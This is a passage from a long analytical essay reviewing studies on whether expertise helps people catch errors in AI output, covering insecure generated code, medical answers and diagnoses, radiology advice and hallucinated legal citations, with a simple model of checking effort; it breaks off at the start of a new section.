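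Attacking the program works better. If someone has written a test that enters a malicious name into the teacher's web page, anyone can run it and see the table disappear. Santos de Moura and colleagues judged 380,800 programs this way, without reading them. But someone who understood the attack had to write the security test for each of their 119 tasks. Like the canning guide, such a test lets novices use an expert's knowledge if an expert has already thought about the kind of program they are building.

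### People who build software by asking for it

Many people now make software without having learned to program. In vibe coding, a person describes what they want, an AI writes the code, and the person judges it mainly by running it. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who do this, split equally among non-developers, novice developers and professionals.

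The three groups tended to agree that AI-generated code was useful for prototypes but often flawed, and that it sometimes looked right but behaved wrongly. They differed more in how they handled it. About 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only people who said they never checked were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely to ask the AI to try again instead of debugging, and to give up because they could not understand its code. But all three groups tended to agree that they usually ran the code once to see if it worked.

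When Fawzy and colleagues controlled for how long people had been vibe coding, how many hours a week they did it and how much they programmed without AI, the differences between the groups were no longer significant. People who programmed more without AI still checked the AI's code more often. This suggests that practice matters more than whether someone is classed as a professional. Experience is still important, because programming without AI is a large part of what separates professionals from non-developers.

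The survey relies on self-reported habits, and professionals may feel they ought to say they check. It also had no questions specifically about security. A non-developer who agrees that AI code is "fragile" may be thinking of crashes and may never have heard of SQL injection, so general awareness of risk may not help them find a particular flaw.

### Programming skill and security skill

Many of the failures in these studies were failures to look, often because people did not know there was anything to look for. They therefore support the view that experts miss errors through inattention less than they seem to. Participant 1008 wasn't lazy, and Mousavi and colleagues' developers knew that security counted. The earlier calculation assumed that effort mainly raises L, the chance of looking in the right place. With insecure code, effort that goes into ordinary tests may not raise L at all, because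 testing with normal names does not reveal what happens with a malicious one. Knowledge therefore affects both L and R, and a general instruction to check the code carefully may help novices even less than the calculation suggested.

People working without AI also wrote a lot of insecure code. Half of Perry and colleagues' unassisted participants failed to write a secure solution to the SQL task, as did every unassisted developer in Mousavi and colleagues' study. Most of these people would probably have missed the same flaw in an AI's answer. Comparing people with and without an assistant shows how much harm the assistant does, but not how much expertise helps people catch its errors.

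The professionals' failures would count more strongly against expertise if the professionals had been security experts. Their expertise was in programming, which is a different skill from securing a connection or handling permissions. Defending the first view this way is risky, because whenever an expert misses an error, someone can reply that they were the wrong kind of expert. To avoid this, researchers would have to test beforehand whether each person knows, for example, that a program should check the name on a certificate, and then see who notices when the AI leaves the check out, which none of these studies did.

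The researchers who marked the work were the closest thing to a group of security experts. In Mousavi and colleagues' study, two people with four years of security experience each reviewed every solution independently and agreed almost perfectly on which flaws it contained, including many that the developers had missed. They had a list of known mistakes to look for and didn't have to get the program working at the same time. The reviewing was also slow in at least one study, where Sandoval and colleagues' three reviewers spent 66 person-hours on 63 short programs, just over an hour per program.

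## Is it knowledge that makes the difference? Evidence from medical answers and diagnoses

None of the coding studies tested security experts and other people on the same AI errors. Medical researchers have come closer, because they can recruit members of the public, students, general doctors and specialists, whose training differs in known ways. If knowledge makes the difference, people with more training should reject more of the AI's wrong answers without also rejecting more of its right ones.

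### Reading without looking anything up

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 questions that people had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online health platform, and had GPT-3, a model from before ChatGPT, answer them. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". From these verdicts, the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low.

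In the main experiment, 96 people recruited online each read ten questions and one answer to each, without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written the answer.

| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthy (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-accuracy AI | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| Low-accuracy AI | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

People rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, but the doctors' answers are a poor standard for comparison. Participants found them harder to understand than the AI's, which may have lowered their other ratings too. Six other physicians, who rated the answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers as a whole and the doctors'.

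Comparing how participants judged the AI's better and worse answers is a better test of whether they could recognize bad ones. They judged 13% of the low-accuracy answers invalid, compared with 5% of the high-accuracy ones. Shekar and colleagues report no significant difference between the two, so participants could tell them apart only slightly, if at all.

In one example, someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure their subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by draining the air through a tube. The AI's answer was that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader who doesn't know what causes the condition has nothing to check this answer against and may mistake its hedging for care.

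Laypeople may be better at this than the 13% suggests, because some of the "low-accuracy" answers may not have been very bad. An answer was put in that class even if three of the four physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes". The four also knew the answers came from an AI, and physicians in this study rated AI answers lower when they knew the source.

Participants could only read and rate the answers, so the study tests whether they could recognize flaws without looking anything up. They said they would be fairly likely to search for more information after a low-accuracy answer (3.88 out of 5) and about as likely after a doctor's answer (3.94), so the flaws do not seem to have prompted the wish to search. The study also can't compare how well laypeople and physicians recognize flaws, because the physicians' verdicts determined which answers counted as flawed.

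### Moles, rashes and four kinds of explanation

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested people with very different amounts of medical knowledge. The preprint describes two experiments, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

In the first experiment, 623 members of the public each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether the mark on the skin was melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or an ordinary mole. An AI system classified ten of the 12 correctly. In the second, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions. The AI correctly diagnosed about 79% of these on average.

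The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four kinds of AI assistance:

- the AI's prediction and its confidence, with no explanation;
- a heat map of the parts of the photograph that had influenced the prediction;
- similar photographs with the same diagnosis;
- a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can analyse images.

The researchers gave GPT-4V the predicted diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it only to explain it. About half the participants judged each photograph before they saw the prediction, and the rest saw it from the start.

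Laypeople were right 69.7% of the time without AI and 75.8% with it. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Assistance | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The kinds of assistance that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Unlike the AI's explanations of the LSAT questions, these kinds of assistance seem to have made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The extra gain and the extra loss from written explanations were not significant separately, but the difference between them was (p = 0.03).

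Written explanations still produced the best results overall, because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. They would therefore improve overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time, if people reacted to it in the same way. The overall improvement came almost entirely from harmless moles, which people identified correctly 11 percentage points more often. Their accuracy on melanomas barely changed.

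The laypeople had some relevant knowledge, because the researchers had taught them a standard checklist of warning signs for melanoma, such as asymmetry and irregular borders, and given them practice questions before they started. But the researchers had also instructed GPT-4V to follow this checklist. In one case the AI wrongly classified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, explaining that its two halves differed. A participant who checked this against the photograph and the checklist could easily have thought it confirmed the diagnosis. To reject the diagnosis, they would have needed to know that harmless moles can have the same signs. The accountant's checklist helped the woman planning her bakery because her forecast failed to match it, but this harmless mole matched the melanoma checklist.

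### How much the physicians had to lose

The physicians seemed to do much better. With the AI's help, the share of cases in which their first diagnosis was right rose from 11.5% to 33%. When the AI was wrong, no kind of assistance changed their accuracy by more than about two points. Written explanations helped them least, although the differences between the four kinds of assistance were not significant.

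Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors. In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians caught the errors. Xu explains there that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against their training.

The results do not establish this. Unaided, physicians ranked the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases and included it among their three choices in only 16.1%, so the diagnosis they had in mind was usually wrong. Wrong advice can lower accuracy only by changing answers that would otherwise have been right, and there were very few of these. The low scores don't imply incompetence, since the physicians had to choose among hundreds of skin diseases from a photograph alone, without examining the patient or asking questions.

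If wrong predictions had harmed physicians in the same proportion as laypeople, the harm would have been very hard to detect. Laypeople with written explanations fell about 21 points from a starting accuracy of about 70%, losing about three in ten of their right answers. The same proportional loss would have taken physicians from 11.5% to about 8%. Around 76 physicians answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and each then saw two or three wrong predictions. If their initial answers were as accurate on those photographs as on the rest, the whole group had about 22 right answers and would have lost six or seven, spread over four kinds of assistance.

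Accuracy also doesn't reflect some of the AI errors that physicians accept. If a patient has eczema and a physician switches from psoriasis to Lyme disease after seeing the AI's prediction, the physician has followed wrong advice, but the score stays at zero because both diagnoses are wrong. Xu and colleagues give examples of photographs on which physicians followed a wrong prediction.

The physicians may also have been reluctant to put the AI's diagnosis first, whether it was right or wrong. Their first diagnosis was right in only 33% of cases, though copying the AI every time would have made it right in about 79%. The right diagnosis was among their three in about 60% of cases, so they often seem to have kept their own first choice and added the AI's below it. This would protect them from wrong advice but also lead them to ignore a lot of good advice, much as the clinicians in the kidney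 trial did. Doctors who were more accurate to begin with have become less accurate when given wrong advice, as the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan did.

Giving physicians the mole photographs as well would have been a fairer test. They would probably have started well above the floor, and the researchers could have compared them directly with the public.

### Physicians and students on the same photographs

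The comparison with medical students is better evidence, because both groups did the same task. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 points lower among people with more knowledge of skin disease than among those with less (2.2 to 12.4). The analysis adjusted each difference for the other, so together they imply a gap of about 14 points between a knowledgeable physician and a less knowledgeable student.

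This supports the view that knowledge helps, but the measure has a floor problem of its own. Consider a physician who ignores the AI completely and is right 11.5% of the time. If the AI is wrong about two photographs, the chance that this physician gets both wrong is

(1 − 0.115)² ≈ 0.78.

The physician would therefore have a 78% chance of missing both and being labeled deferential without having deferred to anything. A student who knows less dermatology would be even more likely to get that label. The gap between the groups may show only that physicians know more diagnoses than students, with or without an AI.

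This distinction may not matter much to a patient, who benefits from a correct diagnosis whether or not the person making it recognized that the AI was wrong. Judged by outcomes, the comparison does suggest that medical knowledge produces more correct overrides, though the gap could be very small. It is weaker evidence that physicians are better at judging the AI. According to Xu and colleagues, students relied on the AI more than physicians did whether it was right or wrong. If so, the groups may have differed mainly in how often they followed the AI, and less in how well they chose when to follow it.

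The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate to begin with. For physicians, this finding follows partly from how deference was defined. It is more informative for laypeople, because someone who is right 70% of the time has only about a 9% chance of getting two photographs wrong on their own. Deferential laypeople were right 65.8% of the time without help, compared with 72.5% for the others.

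Reasoning skill, as well as medical knowledge, may have helped. Participants in the physicians' task took a short reasoning test with questions such as how long 50 printers need to print 50 pages if 10 printers print 10 pages in 10 seconds. The correct answer is 10 seconds, though 50 is tempting. Each extra point on the test was associated with a drop of 4.4 percentage points in the share of deferential people. The statistical evidence for this link was stronger than for the difference between physicians and students. People who question their own first answer may also question an AI's, or high scorers may simply be better at diagnosis. The study can't separate these explanations.

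### Radiologists and other doctors

In an earlier experiment, the doctors' accuracy had much more room to fall. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from a chest X-ray, a short description and a piece of diagnostic advice. The advice was accurate for six patients and inaccurate for two. Human experts had prepared all of it, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI.

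This label did not affect accuracy, so the contrast between the two groups of doctors matters more here. Gaube and colleagues report how many doctors in each group were right about both patients with inaccurate advice, and how many were right about neither. The average accuracies in the first two rows are estimates based on these results and on the reported gap in accuracy between cases with accurate and inaccurate advice.

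| | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis with accurate advice | about 90% | about 75% |
| Right diagnosis with inaccurate advice | about 50% | about 38% |
| Right both times despite inaccurate advice | 28% | 17% |
| Wrong both times with inaccurate advice | 28% | 42% |

Radiologists were right more often than the other doctors when the advice was wrong, which is what matters most to the patient. But their lead was about 13 points with inaccurate advice and 15 with accurate advice, so expertise made them better at the task in general, with no sign of a special advantage at resisting errors. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram study, by contrast, experience mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong. That study was much smaller and deserves less weight, but neither study settles the question.

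The radiologists seemed to recognise bad advice more readily. They rated the quality of inaccurate advice one point lower than that of accurate advice, while the other doctors rated it only 0.4 points lower. Yet the radiologists' accuracy fell by about as much as the other doctors'. Noticing that advice is poor evidently doesn't always lead to a correct diagnosis, though the experiment doesn't show whether the radiologists lacked a better diagnosis or had one and deferred anyway. It also had no group without advice, so the doctors may have made some of the same mistakes on their own.

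Knowing where to look seems to have mattered too. Inaccurate advice was especially harmful on two X-rays with abnormalities in places doctors often miss, behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs. A doctor who knows about these blind spots can check them regardless of the advice. On another X-ray, doctors may have mistaken overlapping ribs for a lump. Gaube and colleagues think the doctors could have reached the right diagnosis by magnifying the image and adjusting its contrast. A little more checking could have helped a doctor who knows what a broken rib or a collapsed lung looks like.

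A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), tested whether a visual aid could make up for less training. The 222 doctors in the study received advice that was always correct, sometimes with marks on the X-ray showing where the problem was. The marks made the less specialised doctors about 6% more accurate and brought them level with the radiologists. The radiologists improved by about 3%, which was not statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that the marks helped one group more than the other. Because none of the advice was wrong, the experiment can't show whether doctors would have caught an error. Misplaced marks might have drawn their attention away from the real problem.

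### When the user has to describe the problem

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the case and the user only had to judge the answer. A person who consults a chatbot about their health also has to decide what to tell it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation by giving 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios and asking what kind of care the patient needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and which medical conditions were relevant. The control group used whatever sources they would normally use at home, and the other participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+.

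Doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario and listed the relevant conditions, so the researchers could check whether the right answer passed from the model to the user.

| Stage | At least one relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% on average |
| Model talking to a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant's final answer | at most 34.5% |

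The fall from the first row to the second is about 26 points on average. Much of it seems to have come from participants leaving out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some people also asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be stress, which limited what the model could suggest. But the models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

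The drop from the second row to the third is larger, about 34 points, and it happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. This looks like a failure to judge the answer, but part of the drop occurred because participants listed fewer conditions than the models did, and so had fewer chances to include a relevant one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, while participants listed 1.33.

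Another comparison avoids this problem. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of those that participants finally listed. Picking at random from the suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants were only slightly better than chance at choosing among them.

These two failures need different remedies. A chatbot that asks good questions could reduce the first without the user knowing any medicine, just as doctors question patients who may not know which symptoms matter. The second remains even if the user tells the model everything, because the user still has to choose between the conditions it suggests. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may ask better questions and make fewer wrong suggestions. But Bean and colleagues caution that better performance by a model alone may not carry over to the people using it.

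Some participants without medical training managed to check the models. One held back a detail of the scenario and used it later to test the conditions the model had suggested. Others steered the conversation away from a mistake. Some errors could be caught with general knowledge alone, as when a model recommended calling a partial American phone number and then the Australian emergency number. But one person, when asked to justify their choice, said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

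The study had no group of doctors, so it can't show how much better a knowledgeable user would have done. Simulated conversations give a hint. Language models played the patient, with instructions to act as if they had no medical knowledge, and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They may have done better because they drew on medical knowledge despite the instructions, or because they passed on the details of the scenario more completely.

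Real participants without a chatbot, the control group, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who used one. The two groups chose the right level of care about equally often. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. A web page that lists the symptoms of several conditions may have helped them identify a relevant one.

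## Which errors need an expert? Evidence from legal answers and invented citations

Suppose the woman with the bakery asks a chatbot to draft a court claim because her landlord has kept her deposit. The draft contains three mistakes. It cites a case that does not exist. It cites a real case as saying that landlords must prove damage before keeping a deposit, but the court did not decide that. It also relies on a real law and correctly describes its 30-day deadline for returning a deposit, but in her state that law covers only homes, and she rents a shop.

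She could catch the invented case by typing its citation into a free database of court decisions. To catch the misdescribed one, she would have to read the decision and understand it. Looking up the deadline for returning deposits would only confirm the 30 days, so to catch the last mistake she would need to suspect that shops and homes have different rules. A lawyer who handles leases would know this at once.

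*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) sorts AI's legal mistakes in much the same way, but adds a category for citing real cases that later courts have overturned. Lawyers find these with a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions have treated a case. Most citators require a subscription, so access can matter more than training for catching these errors.

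### Invented cases

Looking up a citation takes hardly any legal knowledge. R, the chance of recognising the flaw, is high for anyone who searches for an invented case and finds nothing. When a lawyer cites an invented case in a filing, the most likely explanation is that they didn't look it up.

In a New York foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the defendant's lawyer cited six cases that did not exist, and the opposing lawyer noticed. The defendant's lawyer still did not check properly after being caught. The reply brief admitted "a serious error" but cited more invented cases, and the appeal papers ended up with 23 fake citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points to several cases in which lawyers said they had not checked because they lacked time.

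Free databases are incomplete, which makes looking up a citation a little harder than it sounds. Liu and colleagues had AI models check citations with the help of CourtListener, a large free database that returned nothing for 132 genuine citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of these as errors, while GPT-5, which tended to search elsewhere before deciding, flagged 25%. A layperson who gave up after one empty search would make the same mistake and might delete a genuine case. A commercial database would settle many of these doubts, but providers can charge up to $100 per query, so some of a lawyer's advantage in catching invented cases comes from having a subscription. Canada has a free national database, and one tribunal there remarked that confirming a case exists takes only "a simple search".

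Invented cases can also carry real citation numbers. One of Liu and colleagues' examples cited a case called *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, but the number belonged to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A search for the number would have found a decision, so the reader would have had to notice that the name was different, which a careful layperson could do.

### Who gets caught

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material that an AI hallucinated (invented or misstated). He includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, and some in which AI use was only alleged. The database had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

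Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries in October 2026 and found that 885 of 1,492 involved people representing themselves, while 587 involved lawyers. Demir (2026) notes in *Commit or Abstain?* that the database even includes judges' own orders.

It is tempting to conclude that laypeople miss these errors about one and a half times as often as lawyers, but the figures can't show this. For either group, the number of entries is roughly

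entries = N × f × m × c,

where N is the number of court filings that the group drafts with AI, f is the share of drafts containing hallucinated material, m is the chance that the person filing misses it, and c is the chance that a court notices and writes about it. Only m measures how well people catch errors.

Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings lawyers or self-represented people make, so the American figures can't show which group misses errors more often, even if f and c are the same for both. If lawyers made twice as many of these filings as self-represented people, the figures would mean that self-represented people missed errors three times as often as lawyers. If self-represented people made three times as many filings as lawyers, the same figures would mean that they missed errors half as often.

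The other two factors probably differ as well. Self-represented people may rely more on free chatbots, which could raise f. An opposing lawyer has a good reason to check citations, so c may depend on who the opponent is. The database also can't include invented cases that a lawyer caught and deleted before filing, so the lawyers in it are the ones whose checking failed.

The database has a similar bias in the types of error it records. Social Science Space reports that fabricated citations were the most frequent type up to December 2025, but they are the easiest to prove. Demir reports that 933 of 2,203 matters involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. Courts have probably missed more errors of that kind than invented cases, because a search alone is not enough to find them.

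New cases have been falling in 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 376 in the third, and Charlotin mainly credits better AI. Liu and colleagues' results don't fully fit that explanation. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive ChatGPT models and found invented or mismatched citations about 25% of the time with early models, 1.2% with the best 2024 model and 6.6% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The decline since then could be due to newer models, more careful users or courts that no longer comment on every fake.

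In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn used the database to find out which American lawyers were being caught. Of the 129 firms and offices in 114 cases up to October 2025, half were lawyers practising alone and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Small firms may check less carefully, but Pfefferkorn also says that small and solo practices dominate the profession, and the analysis doesn't compare their share of the cases with their share of all court filings. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing because more people read each draft.

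A lawyer in a small firm doesn't necessarily know less law. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff, and says that in many cases the lawyers had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. These lawyers lacked knowledge of AI. The analysis also cannot compare experts with novices, because its 114 cases leave out another 160 that involved self-represented people.

### Real cases that don't support the claim

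To recognize that a case has been misused, the reader has to work out what the court decided. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a misused case can pass a citator search, and that a quick skim may confirm that it concerns a related area of law. A layperson can mistake other parts of a decision for the ruling, such as one side's argument, which the court may set out at length before rejecting it, or remarks that do not bind later courts.

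Anyone with the source text can catch an invented quotation by searching for it. One of the errors that Liu and colleagues planted was much subtler. The original brief said that certain rules could not support a claim by a worker dismissed in retaliation, while the altered version said that no private policy could support such a claim under Kansas law. Both statements have the same subject and outcome, so a reader would have to notice that the second goes much further and know that this matters. The laypeople who caught most of the AI's errors in the study by Irons and colleagues were reading news articles, and they might do much worse with court decisions.

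Demir's experiment shows how an AI can produce a citation like this. Each of 5,314 questions gave an excerpt from a court decision that cited another case, and a model had to choose from a list what the cited case had decided. In 1,670 of the questions, Demir had replaced the right answer with a similar ruling from a different case, so the correct choice was "none". Six language models still chose one of the rulings in 38% to 86% of these questions. Most were small, cheap models with little or no time to reason, so the strongest models may do better. Demir also tested four models that give probabilities instead of writing text, and they chose a ruling in 30% to 61% of the same questions. The most cautious of the four also chose "none" in 26% of the questions where the right ruling was on the list, so it avoided more wrong citations partly by rejecting more good ones.

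Legal publishers sell research tools meant to prevent such errors by finding real documents first and having a language model answer from them. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues tested several, including Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Demir reports that these tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although companies had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it, so these figures include legal errors as well as unsupported citations.

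When a tool retrieves real documents, the cases it cites are more likely to exist. This removes many of the errors that anyone could catch with a lookup, so a larger share of the remaining errors take training to recognise. Specialist tools may therefore make a layperson's answers more accurate but the remaining errors harder for them to find. Lawyers can also miss errors. According to Demir, a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

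*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that compared law students working without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, and with Vincent, a specialist tool that retrieves legal sources. Michigan Law (2025) reports that work done with Vincent contained fewer hallucinations than work done with o1-preview, and about as many as work done without AI. Because all the participants were studying law, the trial doesn't show whether a layperson would have caught the remaining errors.

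AI might also be able to do the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from briefs that lawyers wrote before chatbots, and also used false case summaries written by AI. GPT-5, which could search court decisions and the web, found more than 80% of the invented cases, 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misstated rulings, but only 53% of the wrong page references. It also found real citation mistakes that the lawyers made. But only 41% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. Claude Code, an AI agent running Opus 4.8, was right about 76% of the passages it flagged but found only 63% of the errors.

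These checkers spare a layperson much of the searching, but someone still has to decide which warnings to believe. Liu and colleagues balanced their excerpts from briefs so that half contained a planted error. In real filings with fewer errors, an even smaller share of the warnings would be right. A lawyer could read each flagged case and dismiss the false alarms, while a layperson might weaken a sound argument by deleting everything the checker flagged.

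Correcting an error takes more than removing the false quotation or citation. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed false quotation marks from a brief but left the false statements of law in place. Vaquill AI describes an Oregon case in which someone deleted the fake citations but kept the legal claims that rested on them. The Oregon court called this a cover-up, so dishonesty may explain it better than a lack of skill. But a self-represented person could easily do the same in good faith, because removing a bad citation is simple and finding out what the law is may take a lawyer.

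### When every citation is correct

A legal answer can cite only real cases, describe them all accurately and still be bad advice. Hicks cites research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that needlessly conceded points or left out strong arguments from earlier filings. The second error is an omission, like the missing payroll tax.

Laypeople can also introduce errors by describing their problem wrongly. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that self-represented people often use everyday terms or believe popular misconceptions about the law, and that a model is likely to build its answer on a mistaken premise. The paper doesn't measure this, but an example from another study shows how it can happen. Someone asked for help with their father's traffic ticket, which they said was under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses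 law". ChatGPT repeated the name and explained that the section was about obstructing the road. A lawyer who answered the same question presumed that the ticket was under section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which is about breaking the restrictions on a particular road.

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on how laypeople respond to AI legal advice. Both ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and lawyers answered 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law. In the first two experiments, UK residents read nine answers from each source and rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

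| Participants | Source of the advice | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people, first experiment | Hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 50 other people, first experiment | Shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| 78 people, second experiment | Hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When people did not know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on ChatGPT's than on a lawyer's. When they did know, the difference was not significant. In a third experiment, 110 people rated how likely each answer was to come from a lawyer. Given one answer from each source, they would have rated the lawyer's higher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

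These results are often relevant to arguments about over-reliance, but they do not show that laypeople failed to catch errors, because Schneiders and colleagues did not assess whether the advice was accurate. If ChatGPT's answers were better, people were right to prefer them. The lawyers may also have been at a disadvantage, because they don't normally give advice in a single paragraph. Their answers averaged 170 words, compared with 124 for ChatGPT's. They also used simpler language, so some people may have mistaken the complexity of ChatGPT's answers for quality.

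Telling who wrote an answer is also different from telling whether it is right. The preference was small, and both kinds of advice averaged about 7 out of 9, so people felt fairly confident about acting on either kind.

One pair of answers suggests what they might have missed. A homeowner wrote that the council had refused permission for a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised the homeowner to comply and look for alternatives. The lawyer explained that, unless the property is listed or in a place such as a conservation area, a fence needs no planning permission if it meets certain requirements, which limit its height but not its material or colour. If the lawyer was right, ChatGPT had left out the most useful point. Its answer named real Acts of Parliament and did not contradict itself, so anyone who saw only that answer had little reason to doubt it.

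Lawyers' preferences are no better as evidence that they can detect errors. Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, asked 75 lawyers and law students to rate the correctness and language of legal documents. Participants preferred the documents they believed a person had written to those they believed an AI had written. Such distrust could make lawyers reject more AI answers, good and bad, without making them better at telling the two apart.

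Outside experiments, many laypeople may not check AI answers at all. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 first-hand accounts posted on Reddit by people who had used AI for legal advice. A minority compared answers from several models, and some asked other Reddit users to review the advice before acting on it. Most accounts mentioned no checking. Some of these people may have checked without saying so, and people who post about their legal problems may not be typical.

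Comparing models is likely to help least when the question rests on a mistaken premise, because a second chatbot may accept the premise too. Another Reddit user may know the law and ask about a detail the person left out. For example, if the baker posted her draft, a reader might ask whether she rented a home or a shop.

Legal training alone may not be enough to catch these errors either. Hicks's remedy for a weak argument is a lawyer who knows both the client and the case, and even an excellent lawyer cannot tell that a new brief is missing an argument without having read the earlier briefs. The question described the father as someone who "rode" over a speed bump, so the traffic lawyer had to guess that he was driving a car. His family could have told the lawyer, though they would have needed legal training to judge whether it mattered.

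## Does checking effort pay off more for experts?

Suppose the bakery owner and a lawyer who handles leases each spend another hour checking the owner's draft court claim. Both find the invented case, but the owner might miss the mistake about the real case. The extra hour doesn't help either of them with the third error, because the lawyer saw it at once and the owner has no reason to suspect it.

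The question of moderation is whether, over all the errors people meet, such an hour produces more correct overrides for experts.

### What the catch model predicts

On the first view, the chance of catching an error is L × R, where L is the chance that the person looks at it and R is the chance that they recognise it when they look. Suppose careful checking raises L from 0.3 to 0.9 for everyone. A novice who recognises 10% of the errors they look at goes from catching 3% of all errors to catching 9%, a gain of six percentage points. An expert who recognises 60% goes from 18% to 54%, a gain of 36 points.

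Whether this counts as moderation depends on the scale. Both people now catch three times as many errors as before. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum,

log P(catch) = log L + log R,

and on this scale effort adds exactly the same amount for the expert as for the novice. If researchers compare odds instead, as they often do for yes-or-no outcomes, the expert's odds of a catch rise 5.3-fold and the novice's 3.2-fold. They could therefore report a strong interaction, a weaker one or none at all from the same data. For deciding who should do the checking, percentage points are the most useful scale, because they correspond to the number of errors caught.

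The model also more or less assumes its conclusion, since multiplying by R always favours the person with the higher R. A model that adds expertise and checking together can give the opposite result. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) treats a reviewer's skill and an automated checker as two sources of evidence about the same error. In its model the two are mostly substitutes, so the better the checker, the less an extra unit of human skill reduces errors. Skill and checker reinforce each other only when reviewers must keep false alarms below about 2.3%, and then only over a range where reviewers catch fewer than half the errors. To illustrate with invented numbers, a checker that raised a novice's catch rate from 26% of errors to 79% in such a model would raise an expert's only from 64% to 91%.

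Expertise and effort seem to multiply when checking means rereading, but they seem closer to adding when it means consulting an outside source, such as a good canning guide. Experts also gain little from extra effort if they would have seen the flaw at a glance, as the accountant did with the missing payroll tax. So the model predicts a large advantage for experts only when the flaw takes effort to find and the extra checking brings in no outside knowledge.

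### When overriding pays

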